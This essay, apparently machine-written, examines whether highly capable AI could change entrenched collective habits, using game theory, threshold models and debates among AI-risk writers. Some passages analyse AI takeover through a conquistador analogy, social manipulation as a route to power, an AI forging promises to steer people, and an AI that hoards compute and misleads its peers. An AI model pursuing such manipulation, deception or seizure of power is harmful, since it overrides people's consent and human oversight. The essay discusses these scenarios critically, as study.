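# Whether highly capable AI systems could shift entrenched collective human behaviour

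## How a group gets stuck with a habit its members would drop

Many habits and institutions persist even though most of the people in them would prefer something else. Philosophers and social scientists explain this mainly with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The prospect of highly capable AI, meaning a system that outperforms the best humans at most intellectual work, including planning and persuasion, raises the practical question of whether such a system could change collective behaviour that people have failed to change themselves. Some writers expect that enough intelligence would solve most problems of this kind. Others think that authority and conflicting interests limit what intelligence can achieve, or that culture shifts without anyone steering it. Much of the disagreement is about why a given habit persists, because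 the reasons differ from case to case and so do the remedies.

Suppose ten colleagues answer work messages late in the evening, though all of them would rather not. The team settles questions at night, so anyone who stops alone misses the discussion and looks less committed. Everyone therefore keeps answering, and a newcomer might well conclude that the team likes working at night. Such a habit is entrenched, meaning that it persists after people have reason to abandon it.

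### One habit, two games

Suppose that answering at night is worth 2 to each person, on a scale that weighs their evenings against their standing at work. Stopping is worth 5 if at least seven of the other nine also stop, since the team then leaves its decisions until morning, and 0 otherwise. A person who stops while everyone else keeps answering falls from 2 to 0, and a person who starts answering again after everyone has stopped falls from 5 to 2. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by changing their own choice while the others keep to theirs. The team is in the worse of the two. This is called a coordination failure, because everyone would be better off if they all changed together but nobody gains by changing alone.

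Each person's choice depends on what they expect the others to do. If they think the chance that at least seven others will stop is *p*, stopping is worth 5*p* on average and answering is worth 2, so stopping is the better choice only if *p* is above 40%. Someone who thinks each of the nine colleagues is as likely to stop as not, independently of the others, should put *p* at about 9%. To reach 40%, they would have to think each colleague about 68% likely to stop. A cleverer colleague with the same beliefs would make the same choice. The team's behaviour will change if its members come to expect something different of one another, or if the payoffs change. For example, a guarantee that nobody who stops will end up with less than 2 would make stopping safe however unlikely they think the others are to stop.

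A convention is a behaviour people follow because they expect others to follow it, such as driving on one side of the road. The philosopher David Lewis based his 1969 account of convention on the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 analysis of pure coordination games. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, trace Lewis's account to the insight that people need a distinctive social competence to solve coordination problems. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, stresses that people who follow a convention have harmonious interests. Strangers who meet may bow, shake hands or put their palms together, but each wants to use the greeting the other expects, and someone who gets it wrong mostly embarrasses himself.

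Lewis also gave the first explicit analysis of common knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* entry, which finds an early form of the idea in David Hume's writing of 1740. Common knowledge is what everyone knows, knows that everyone knows, and so on. In the entry's example, every student knows that the instructor will be late but may not know whether the others do. If one of them mentions it aloud, it becomes common knowledge. Likewise, the ten colleagues may have complained to their partners at home for years without any effect on the team. Lewis made common knowledge a requirement for a convention, which some game theorists find too strict because new conventions could then hardly ever take hold in a large society. The colleagues can manage with less than common knowledge, since a belief above 40% is enough, though an open conversation is probably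 the easiest way to produce one.

Suppose instead that the boss notices who is still at work, so that a person who goes on answering after the others have stopped gets 6, while the other payoffs stay the same. Answering is then the better choice whatever the others do, since it gets a person 2 rather than 0 if few of them stop, and 6 rather than 5 if most of them do. No value of *p* is high enough to change that. Even if all ten promised to stop and believed one another, each would still gain by breaking the promise. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Such cases are called collective action problems here, meaning that each person gains by not contributing even when all the others do, so an agreement won't hold by itself.

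| One person's choice | Fewer than seven others stop | At least seven others stop |
|---|---|---|
| Stop answering | 0 | 5 |
| Keep answering, no reward from the boss | 2 | 2 |
| Keep answering, the boss rewards it | 2 | 6 |
| Keep answering, the boss rewards it but colleagues disapprove | 2 | 4 |

The last row shows the usual informal remedy, a social norm, which is a behaviour people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not. Bicchieri argues that a norm of cooperation is never an equilibrium of the original prisoner's dilemma. Once people hold the norm, however, their payoffs change, and they are in a coordination game with two equilibria, one in which everybody cooperates and one in which nobody does. If disapproval lowers the late answerer's payoff by 2, an agreement to stop can last, because when the others stop, stopping is worth 5 and answering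 only 4. But people need more confidence than before that the others will stop. Answering is still worth 2 if the others do not stop, and with these payoffs stopping is the better choice only when *p* is above two thirds.

Norms can also keep a bad arrangement in place. *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006), describes a society in which many people condemn corruption and the law forbids it, yet bribery is widespread and tolerated. Her explanation is that people prefer to follow a norm only if they expect others to follow it and to think that they should too, so their private opinion of the practice may count for little. She also gives the example of honour killing, where a family that refuses to kill a daughter accused of unchastity loses its standing, and its other daughters may not find husbands. If everyone else had dropped the code,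 a family that kept to it would lose a daughter and gain no honour. All might be better off without the code, but no family can safely be the first to give it up. A norm is harder to leave than a convention in that other people regard a breach as an injury to themselves and punish it.

### Thresholds

The ten colleagues are all alike, but in most groups some people change readily and others hardly at all. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) showed how much a group's behaviour depends on the exact mix. He gave each person a threshold, the share of others who must have changed before that person will too. At that point, the person begins to gain more than they lose by joining in. In one everyday example, people sit impatiently through a boring lecture because too few others have left.

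Granovetter's best-known example is a crowd of a hundred people in a square who might riot. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all hundred are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the first window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold has moved only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that a newspaper would describe radicals in the first square and solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker in the second.

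If *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and *r*(*t*) is the share who have joined by step *t*, then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]. For example, if 60% have joined, the share taking part at the next step is the share with thresholds of 60% or less. The process stops when the two shares are equal. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the condition for everyone to join, with thresholds counted in people: for every whole number *L* from zero up to one less than the size of the group, more than *L* people must have thresholds of *L* or lower. A group can fail this test even if its members are very keen on the change. If every member has a threshold of one, they will all wait for somebody else to begin.

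The colleagues with their messages are in that position, each with a threshold of seven. Seven out of ten is also their tipping point, the share of a group that must change before the rest follow of their own accord. Real tipping points may be much lower. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* (Andrighetto and Vriens, 2022) cites an experiment on simple conventions in which a quarter of the group was enough.

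Granovetter's model probably makes groups look more fragile than they are, because he assumed that people know their own thresholds exactly and never act too early. Macy and Evtushenko simulated crowds whose members occasionally join early or fail to join when their threshold is reached, with an average error rate of about 3% in one version. The outcome then rarely depended on a single missing person, since someone else eventually joined by mistake. In groups with too few instigators, the same small errors could set off an unexpected cascade. These results come from models, and Granovetter did not test his on an actual crowd. They still suggest that anyone hoping to start a change deliberately needs to know how thresholds vary and who can see whom, as well as whether most people favour the change, to predict what will happen. With that knowledge, recruiting a few people in the right places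 may sometimes be enough.

### Four causes of persistence

A habit that its members would drop can persist for four reasons, and an outsider who sees only the behaviour cannot tell them apart.

In a pure coordination failure, people want the change and know that others want it too, but they lack assurance that enough of them will move at the same time. Müller (2024), in *Bad social norms rather than bad believers*, makes a similar point about norms that coordinate, saying that the people who follow them already want the result and are only unsure how to get it. Whoever wants to end such a habit has to choose a replacement and a date, and make both known in a way that people believe and think others believe. People who all want to agree on a replacement can still disagree about which one to choose. Bicchieri describes two parties who must settle on a signalling code, red or blue. Each gets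 nothing if they fail to match, but if they match, one party gets 2 from blue and 1 from red, and the other gets the reverse.

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people privately reject a norm but believe that most others accept it. *Modelling social norms* (Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez, 2024) reviews an early model by the economist George Akerlof that helps to show how this works. In the model, a person who breaks a norm makes a material gain but loses reputation in proportion to the share of people who support the norm. Suppose the gain is 3 and the loss is 10 times that share. Someone with no attachment to the norm will then break it if fewer than 30% support it. If only 20% support it but everyone believes that 80% do, each person expects to lose 8 and gain 3 by breaking it, so they all comply. Each then takes the others' compliance as evidence that support is high.

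In *Now out of Never*, Kuran (1991) used this idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone, including the revolutionaries. He uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's private preferences in public. East Europeans who hid their dislike of communist rule misled one another about the chances of a successful uprising, and so made governments they despised look invincible. Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview that falsifying one's preferences is unpleasant, so opposition can grow explosively once enough people lose their fear of speaking.

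The remedy for pluralistic ignorance is a credible account of what people really think, delivered so that everyone knows the others have received it too. The account must also be safe to give. Kuran notes that the Czechoslovak government conducted opinion research, and that every issue of its bulletin reminded pollsters not to share the results even with their friends. Publishing the figures might have persuaded people that others would join them in the street, and although the secret police would have remained, the risk to each person falls as a crowd grows.

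In a collective action problem, information can make matters worse. Andrighetto and Vriens point out that when a norm demands a sacrifice, expecting others to comply gives a selfish person a reason to leave the sacrifice to them. They count climate change and vaccine hesitancy among the problems with this structure. For such a norm to hold, people must also expect disapproval or another penalty if they don't contribute, and they must see that violations are punished. Ending a habit of this kind therefore requires a way to observe who contributes and a reward or penalty that outweighs the gain from holding back. It also requires people willing to punish violators, a chore each would rather leave to others.

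The remaining cause is a vested interest, a person or group that gains from the present arrangement and would lose from the change, so that the change would no longer leave everyone better off. In the coordination game, this could be a manager outside the team who benefits from the late replies. The ten colleagues would gain 3 each by stopping, or 30 in all. If the manager would lose 20, the colleagues can offer 2.1 each and everyone comes out ahead, provided that each keeps the promise and the manager trusts them to. If the manager would lose 40, the colleagues cannot offer enough, and the change requires somebody with the power to overrule the manager. Vested interests also benefit from their opponents' collective action problems, because a small group with much to lose will organise, while each member of a large group with a little to gain leaves the effort to the others.

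The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky covers much of the same ground in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), under three headings. The first is decisions made by people who would gain little, or would lose, by making the right one. These people include officials with no stake either way as well as vested interests. The second is asymmetric information, where somebody knows what is wrong but cannot convince the decision-makers, who cannot tell a true warning from the many false ones they hear. Pluralistic ignorance is similar, except that everyone holds a piece of the missing information and conceals it. The third is coordination failure, where a system is stuck in one equilibrium when a better one exists. For example, scientists submit papers to an expensive journal because hiring committees value it, and committees value it because the best scientists submit there. Yudkowsky also counts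 the prisoner's dilemma as a coordination problem. Keeping it separate is useful here because a plan that everyone believes in can end a coordination failure but cannot by itself end a prisoner's dilemma.

In Yudkowsky's main example, several causes together kept a practice in place. American hospitals went on giving some infants an intravenous feed based on soybean oil after small studies had linked it with liver damage. Researchers stood to gain little from running the large trial that might have settled the matter, doctors could easily miss the existing evidence, and regulations restricted the sale of the alternative. He warns that funding the trial would not have solved the problem on its own. Many entrenched practices also have several causes, and a remedy for one may fail because the others keep the habit in place.

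### Three claims about what AI could do

People easily confuse three claims about AI and entrenched behaviour. The weakest is that AI could change such behaviour at all. Anything that alters a behaviour's drawbacks or people's expectations on a large scale can do that. Andrighetto and Vriens recall that shaking hands, an age-old custom, suddenly became inappropriate after the outbreak of COVID-19. No one had planned that change, and a technology that a billion people use could unsettle habits in the same way.

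Steering a change means bringing about a particular result chosen beforehand and making it last. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, hold that individuals can do little to change an established norm unless they influence a large or powerful enough group. They add that legislatures have procedures for changing laws, whereas people learn unwritten norms by watching what others do and punish, and usually find them very hard to change deliberately. Gavrilets and colleagues review models in which norms can be highly open to manipulation, but attempts to change them can also backfire, for instance when people feel that their freedom is threatened and do the opposite. Hidden preferences make steering harder still. If Kuran is right that revolutions will continue to take the world by surprise, an agent might be able to set off a cascade without being able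 to predict how far it will run.

The strongest claim is that AI could steer a change without force, meaning without threats of violence or legal penalties like those behind Sweden's move to driving on the right in 1967. This is most plausible for pure coordination failures and pluralistic ignorance, where people already want the result. Collective action problems need penalties, though the disapproval of colleagues may be enough, and a vested interest may accept compensation if the gains are large enough to cover it. A method that avoids force may still be unacceptable. A system could get the ten colleagues to stop answering at night by sending each of them forged promises from the other nine. If they believed the forgeries, all ten would stop and be better off, but they would still have reason to object to being deceived.

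## The view that enough intelligence solves most coordination failures

Some people who expect highly capable AI think it would end most coordination failures, and could do so without deceiving anyone. A commenter on the forum LessWrong stated this view in 2025, in reply to AI safety researcher Stephen Casper's post. *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* argues that AI safety researchers put too much effort into making AI systems do what their operators intend, and too little into institutions that keep the operators in check. Casper compares AI with nuclear technology. Engineers have made weapons and power stations that reliably do what their users want, but the world is still in permanent danger of nuclear war.

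The commenter replied that humanity will not keep facing its present coordination problems once it has systems far more competent than people, provided that people can control those systems or give them the right goals. The commenter considered most coordination problems "things you can solve by being smarter", using "high-integrity" methods that would probably do less harm than past ones. Casper, who posts as scasper, suspected that they disagreed about whether a small regime would displace ordinary institutions, which he considers unlikely and dangerous to take for granted. The commenter denied that this was the disagreement, and said that institutions would change as they already had with the internet and widespread democracy, and that some institutional challenges would remain. The commenter was describing what intelligence makes possible, and did not expect events to go that way.

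The nuclear comparison only slightly weakens this view, since a bomb cannot help to negotiate a treaty and a highly capable AI perhaps could. But to solve a coordination failure, intelligence has to change what people know about one another or find an option they did not have before. Better reasoning by the people involved is not enough, since cleverer colleagues with the same doubts about one another would still answer messages at night.

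A conditional pledge is one such option. Each colleague signs a promise to stop answering at night, which takes effect only if at least seven others sign. If too few sign, nobody is bound and everyone still gets 2. If enough sign, each signer gets 5. Signing is therefore safe, whatever a person expects the others to do. The pledge does not help with the collective action problem that the boss's reward creates, because a signer would still gain by breaking the promise.

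### A superior power

Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) is an influential account of collective action problems. It uses the name of Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, for competition in which everyone gives up something valuable but no one's relative position changes. Its examples include arms races and governments that cut taxes to attract business from one another.

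In one example, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700. An owner who then switches the filter off saves $300 and loses $1 to the added pollution, no matter how many others have done the same. Earnings therefore drift back to zero. The owners all understand this, so explaining it again would not help.

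Alexander also describes a society whose members all give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day. They all hate the rules that require this, but the rules also require everyone to join in killing anyone who refuses the shocks or fails to help with the killing. Unlike the lake example, this trap could be ended by a single credible announcement that nobody will enforce the rules any longer, and afterwards no one would gain by going back. Alexander treats the two as cases of one evil, but the difference matters a good deal for what intelligence could do about them.

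An inspector of ordinary ability could stop the pollution of the lake if he had the power to fine each polluter $300 a month. Governments routinely enforce rules like this, but they also compete with one another, and Alexander doubts that a strict society could keep up with unconstrained rivals abroad. He concludes that only a power with no rivals can permanently end the race to the bottom. "The opposite of a trap is a garden", he writes, and he hopes for a superintelligent gardener that looks after human values everywhere.

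He takes this hope from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a dominant AI, a tyranny, a democratic world government, or a set of global norms with effective enforcement. Each would be able to settle problems that separate powers would leave unsolved.

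Alexander and the LessWrong commenter are therefore defending different claims, though both expect AI to solve coordination failures. The commenter expects it to do so through honest problem-solving that changes institutions but leaves them in place. Alexander's gardener succeeds because nobody can outcompete it, and its intelligence matters mainly because it put the gardener in that position and offers some protection against governing badly. The gardener is therefore a poor example of changing behaviour without force. Having a single ruler also shifts some of the coordination problem inside the government. Human dictators depend on officials and generals who compete for influence, and spend much of their effort keeping them in line. An AI might be built without such internal rivalries, but a mistake in its goals would then have no outside check.

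*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, objects that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume wholly selfish people, and that his conclusions change if people are only 95% selfish. Whether that much concern for others is enough depends on the costs and the number of people affected. Suppose each fish farmer values a dollar lost by someone else at five cents. Switching off a filter costs the other 999 farms $999 in all, which the farmer counts as about $50, well below the private gain of $299. The farmer would keep the filter on only if he valued other people's dollars at about thirty cents or more. On a lake with six thousand farms and the same costs, five cents would be enough. A little concern for others can therefore sustain cooperation in some cases where each act does a small harm to very many people, provided that people add up the harm to everyone affected,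 which in large groups they often don't.

### The argument in four steps

The commenter's version is more relevant to entrenched habits, and it is more persuasive with the steps written out. A capable agent finds an arrangement that people would prefer and works out who will resist it. It then designs a change that each party can accept and carries it out by talking with everyone concerned, in millions of conversations if necessary.

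Finding a better arrangement is mostly a matter of intelligence when the facts are available, but often they are not. Under pluralistic ignorance, the crucial fact is what people privately think, which they have been hiding for good reasons. An AI system could infer some of this from what they write and do. To learn the rest, it would have to ask them, and they would answer truthfully only if they trusted the system and its owner not to pass their answers to a boss or the police.

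Predicting resistance is harder. As with Granovetter's crowd, a forecast may depend on the thresholds of particular people, who may not know their own thresholds. But an agent that can watch and adjust doesn't need to predict the whole course of a change. It does need access to people's behaviour, which somebody must grant or the agent must take.

Superior intelligence probably helps most in designing the change. Suppose the manager would lose 40 if the late replies stopped, more than the colleagues can compensate for. A clever agent might ask why the manager wants late replies. If the only reason is that clients abroad need answers by morning, software could answer the routine questions, and the manager's loss might drop to 5. The apparent conflict of interests would then have been partly due to the lack of a better option. Holders of this view can fairly say that critics underrate this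 possibility because they picture an AI bargaining over existing options and forget that it could invent new ones. But some managers want late replies because they like having people at their command, and there is no substitute for that.

Parties may fail to reach a deal even when it would benefit all of them. *LLMs as Trusted Mediators* gives three reasons, using the example of two AI laboratories that might both accept a pause in development. First, a laboratory that reveals it would accept a six-month pause gives its rival something to exploit. Second, it cannot make its offer conditional on whether the rival is secretly willing to pause. Third, if the talks fail, each side has learned things about the other that it can use later, so even trying to negotiate carries a risk. Greater intelligence on one side makes the first problem worse, because a cleverer rival can do more with an admission.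 An intermediary could remove all three problems, but only if both sides trust it to keep secrets and favour neither.

Bostrom's book offers the most support for the last step, carrying out the change. He lists social manipulation among the skills that could give an AI great power, and thinks a system that excelled at it could recruit human supporters and persuade states and organisations to adopt a course of action. As the word "manipulation" suggests, he does not limit the skill to honest means. Experiments already show that AI systems can change individual people's minds, but that is less than changing what a group does. Private conversations may convince a million people that a custom is bad and still leave each of them unsure whether anyone else has heard the same argument. The system would have to tell each person truthfully what the others had said, and they would have to believe it.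 A public announcement by someone they already trust might be more effective.

Where the habit is a collective action problem, the last step also requires penalties. An AI could write excellent rules for the fish farms, but someone would still have to give it, or the inspector who takes its advice, the power to collect $300. Running the conversations also takes money and computing power, which a useful enough system could earn. Trust and official authority are harder to get because they depend on other people's decisions. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, among others, thinks intelligence stops being much help at this point.

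The commenter could reply that intelligence can also earn trust and office. People hand decisions to advisers with a long record of being right, and a system that had settled a thousand small disputes fairly might be asked to settle a large one. This seems plausible in fields like bridge building, where people can check whether the bridge stands, but not in fields like marriage customs or taxation, where it is much harder to check whether an adviser was right and those who lost out will say the advice was wrong.

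### Small forces and large societies

A bolder reply is that a sufficiently skilful agent can acquire power that nobody meant to hand over, as people have done before. Daniel Kokotajlo's talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, based on his earlier essays, uses three cases to argue against what he considers a simplistic model, in which an agent needs more power than the rest of the world combined to take over the world.

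Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with around five hundred soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had fewer than two hundred men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. In the same period, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized key ports around the Indian Ocean with forces that were tiny compared with the region's populations. Kokotajlo argues that if modest advantages in equipment, experience and cunning were enough for these men, an AI with a larger advantage might not need to start with much either.

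Historians' main objection is that disease helped the Spanish. Smallpox killed a great many people in the Aztec capital during the war, and an epidemic may have helped start the civil war that had divided the Incas before Pizarro arrived. An AI could not count on similar luck. Afonso's campaigns are the best answer to this objection, because disease gave the Portuguese no such advantage in Asia. However, they had better ships and guns at sea, and Afonso took ports and sea lanes, a much smaller achievement than taking over the societies inland.

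Weapons raise a similar doubt, since the Spaniards' success may have come partly from steel and horses rather than intelligence. *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, a list of forecasts written before further reading, predicted that guns had mattered little in Mexico except as a shock to people who had never encountered them. It ranked steel armour first among the Spaniards' technologies, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns, with only 20% confidence in the exact order. These guesses do not settle how much of the result was due to skill. An AI might invent weapons of its own, but that possibility concerns technology and force, and has little bearing on whether people can be talked out of a custom.

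The objection about local allies is the most interesting because it can support either side. By one estimate, 98% of Cortés's army were native allies, from peoples who resented paying tribute to the Aztecs or had long been at war with them. On one reading, the Spaniards mainly joined a local war on the winning side. On another, Cortés did what a clever agent would do, and gave many groups an occasion to rise together when none had dared to rise alone. On this second reading, the conquest partly solved a coordination failure. The allies overthrew the Aztecs but came under Spanish rule, which few of them can have intended.

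The choice of cases is also a problem, because small expeditions that failed are less famous. Pánfilo de Narváez led about three hundred men into Florida in 1528, and four survived. Three successes show that such a takeover is possible, which is enough for Kokotajlo's argument against the simple model, but they provide very little evidence of how often such attempts succeed.

Even if the conquistadors had always succeeded, that would not show that they could change people's habits. When Pizarro seized Atahualpa, he gained control of an emperor whom millions already obeyed, and who could still order his subjects to collect a ransom of gold and silver. The Spaniards used this habit of obedience and did not have to alter it. The customs they did want to end were harder to change. In the early 1600s, more than seventy years after the conquest, church authorities in Peru were still running campaigns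 against native worship, with the power to whip and imprison. The conquests are therefore fairly good evidence that a small, skilful group can capture an office, but they are poor evidence that it can then change what people do at home, and no evidence that high-integrity methods work.

### Whether coordination is one problem

Alexander's essay encourages readers to see a single enemy behind both arms races and polluted lakes. *Meditations on Mot*, a dialogue responding to it, objects that blaming coordination failure explains too much. In the dialogue, Carl blames most of the world's suffering on Mot, the Canaanite god of death, who stands for the lack of technology. He sees Mot at work wherever a patient has an incurable disease or a child grows up poor. His friend Allen protests that no single force holds technology back. Lacking a technology is the normal state of things, he says, and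 getting out of it is hard. Carl agrees and asks why the same isn't true of coordination.

Carl thinks we should expect discord, and that people have occasionally escaped it through inventions. He thinks the limited liability company, which lets strangers invest together without risking all they own, did as much to spread prosperity as the steam engine. Such inventions need new concepts, as science does. They need years of tedious work, as large engineering projects do, including building trust with the people affected and fixing whatever goes wrong. They also need protection against hijacking, as computer systems do, since fascist and communist despots both rose by praising cooperation. Carl criticises Alexander for treating "coordinate" as if it meant "put one party in charge".

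This is a good objection to the gardener, but it is weaker against the commenter's view and may even support it. If coordination is a kind of science and engineering, a system that outperforms the best scientists and engineers ought to be good at it. People who hold the commenter's view can therefore give up Moloch as an explanation and keep their prediction. They can add that progress in coordination would speed up progress in other technologies, because which technologies a society builds depends on how its members coordinate. But they would have to give up the suggestion that the solutions would come quickly. An AI could draft a thousand new rules for the ten colleagues in a minute, but the colleagues would have to live under one of them for a year or so to find out whether those who stopped answering at night missed their promotions.

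People disagree about how much easy progress remains. *Don't sleep on Coordination Takeoffs* claims that almost none of the twentieth century's decision theorists, economists and mathematicians spent even an hour a week on humanity's coordination problems. If that is right, many of these problems may persist because hardly anyone capable has tried to solve them, and a large supply of cheap intelligence would make a great difference. The counterargument is that people have made fortunes by solving such problems. Uber matches drivers with passengers, and Facebook is useful to each person because the others are on it. Given such large rewards, one would expect clever people to have taken the easy opportunities already.

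The second argument is convincing for problems whose solution somebody can sell. But no founder gets rich by helping ten colleagues stop answering messages, or by helping villages give up honour killing, so too little effort may well have gone into such problems. The case for intelligence looks best there, provided people want the change and nobody powerful opposes it. The research group Forethought defends a milder form of the view that does not depend on superintelligence. It argues that near-term AI could make it much easier for groups to find deals that benefit everyone and to hold one another to them.

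Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* also warns that the same tools could help companies fix prices, and could aid crime rings and even coups. A price war is a coordination failure for the companies involved, but it benefits their customers. Some people are wary of coordination in general for similar reasons. In the discussion of *Don’t sleep on Coordination Takeoffs*, one participant suggests that many have learned to resist an invitation to sing together today in case it becomes an invitation to a mass suicide tomorrow. A system that was very good at bringing people together would give them more reason to be suspicious, and it could not easily reassure them, because its skill in argument would be part of what they feared.

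## The view that authority and interests are the limit, not intelligence

People who distrust a persuasive AI can refuse to cooperate with it. Some writers think bad arrangements persist far more because of such refusals, and the interests behind them, than because of a shortage of intelligence. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (2025), Fukuyama recalls an engineer at a leading AI company suggesting in a talk that AI would soon be able to provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. Fukuyama does not claim to know whether superintelligence is possible, but he thinks it would make little difference to these cities because engineers already know what a good municipal water system looks like.

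### A city without clean water

In Fukuyama's example, residents do not want to pay more for a new water system, unionised workers at the water authority do not want to lose their jobs to automation, and business owners do not want the streets torn up for new pipes. The finance minister has other priorities and can't raise taxes. In many poor countries, gangs also buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices, and they will use violence against anyone who gets in their way. Fukuyama writes that a superintelligent machine might understand all this but would have "no way of overcoming" it.

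These objections have different causes, and some would be much easier to meet than others.

| Who objects | Probable cause | What might change their position |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | Collective action problem, if people who don't pay get the water anyway; otherwise they may simply think it costs too much | Meters, a lower price, proof that the water will arrive |
| Water workers | Vested interest | Guaranteed jobs or a payment, if they trust the city |
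| Business owners | Vested interest, but a temporary one | Quicker digging, night work, compensation |
| Finance minister | Perhaps none of the four, since the other priorities may be better ones | A cheaper design, or a loan that water bills repay |
| Armed water sellers | Vested interest backed by violence | Police, or possibly a buyout |

The business owners are probably the easiest to satisfy, because better engineering can shrink their loss. The workers are harder to satisfy. The city could promise to keep them on, but once the new pumps were running it would no longer need their consent and might well break the promise. A clever adviser could suggest paying them in advance, or putting the money in a fund that the city cannot touch. Some residents buy water from the gangs at extortionate prices, so piped water could cost them less. Anyone who identified these households would find many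 supporters for the project.

The gangs are different because paying armed men to leave gives others a reason to take up arms, and the city could hardly enforce the deal in court if the men took the money and stayed.

If each of the five groups can stop the project, and a plan has an independent 80% chance of winning over each one, it will win over all five only about 33% of the time. If better planning and bargaining raised each chance to 95%, the project would succeed about 77% of the time. Fukuyama's argument does not allow for this sort of gain, although he says himself that what these cities lack is an implementation plan, which a capable AI could presumably help write. But if the gangs will never agree, the project cannot succeed however well the other negotiations go. The city then needs a police force willing and able to confront the gangs, which no plan can replace.

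Fukuyama does not name a city, so his example is an illustration and not a case study. It is also a hard case, because intelligence can do most about behaviour that persists when people hide what they think or are waiting only for an assurance that others will move. In his example, nobody hides what they think and hardly anyone is waiting only for that assurance. The example is a good answer to the engineer, but a weaker one to somebody who hopes that AI could help ten colleagues stop answering messages at night.

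### Why the cleverest people do not rule

The water sellers have power without being especially clever. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, thinks this is normal. When someone asked him what intelligence is, he said it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that, by that definition, the most intelligent people in the world would be Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived.

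If intelligence means the ability to get one's way, enough of it would solve coordination failures by definition, so the claim is uninformative. If it means skill with abstract concepts, Patel suspects that it correlates with extreme power even more weakly than height does. He thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to collaborate. Authority is the accepted right to give orders or set rules that others follow. Trump has a great deal of it because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and he would have much less if he left office, even though his intelligence would be unchanged. Patel thinks games like Go and Diplomacy give a misleading picture of how intelligence relates to power because their designers isolated strategic reasoning from everything else.

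Intelligence could help considerably in gaining power even though physicists do not run the world. Suppose intelligence and power have a correlation of 0.4 and both follow a bell curve. A person with one-in-a-million power is about 4.75 standard deviations above the average, so their expected intelligence is 0.4 times that, or 1.9 standard deviations above the average, which is roughly the top 3%. We should therefore expect power to go to people who are fairly bright and also ambitious, well connected and lucky.

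Patel's point about groups is stronger. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) similarly compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans because he lives among people who have accumulated knowledge for thousands of years and built banks, shops and telephones that help them coordinate. Much of Bob's power comes from other people's intelligence, and very little from his own.

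Grace is questioning the argument that AI would overpower humanity, but several of her doubts also apply to whether it could reform a custom. One is that being somewhat cleverer than any human would not make an individual a match for a society. The Manhattan Project still took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Another is that what people can do depends on whether others employ, pay, listen to or elect them, and humans may choose not to do these things for AI systems.

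Grace also doubts that intelligence outweighs advantages like money, allies and evident trustworthiness. By her rough figures, people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and Mensa, the society for people with high scores, "isn't a major force in the world". She answers the objection that humans are too similar for such comparisons to show much by arguing that the gap between the best and worst chess players is large, perhaps comparable to the gap between amateur play and random moves. But nobody has observed a mind far above the human range, and pay differences between people are weak evidence of what one could do.

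Grace's most useful idea here may be headroom, the room for improvement above human performance. Noughts and crosses has none, because competent people already play it perfectly. Grace guesses that most important tasks have a lot, but she also describes a possible future in which better advertisements soon meet better resistance and most social conflicts remain intractable. Headroom in bargaining depends on what the parties stand to gain or lose. An ideal negotiator can find a deal that a clumsy one would miss, but if the objectors to the water system would lose more than everyone else gains, no such deal exists, and the negotiator has to look for a different project.

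### Geniuses with bad incentives

Another argument applies even if everyone involved is brilliant. One thought experiment imagines a society of artificial minds that are equally intelligent, free of greed, and interested only in continuing to exist and improve. They share a limited supply of computing power and learn from one another's different approaches. One gets slightly ahead and uses its lead to acquire more and more computing power. It can foresee that it will crowd out the others and eventually damage the society it depends on. But it carries on because the others will be harmed first, and its own loss is too distant to outweigh the gain.

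Alexander's fish farmers, who all understand why their lake is dirty, are in much the same position. In the thought experiment, the others can stop the leader only with a rule that limits whoever is ahead, and even then the leader tends to gain an advantage some other way. If they cap computing power, the leader may look for better data or for influence over whoever writes the rules. The leader can also mislead the others about how much they are losing.

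The rule that rescues them is still a product of intelligence. They accept it because any of them might be the one to get ahead, and people who put their hopes in AI expect it to propose bargains like this. The agreement has to come early, because a mind that is already far ahead no longer has that reason to accept it. An AI adviser would therefore be more useful for writing rules about a new resource than for reforming a water market whose winners can already defend their position.

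### Marginal returns to intelligence

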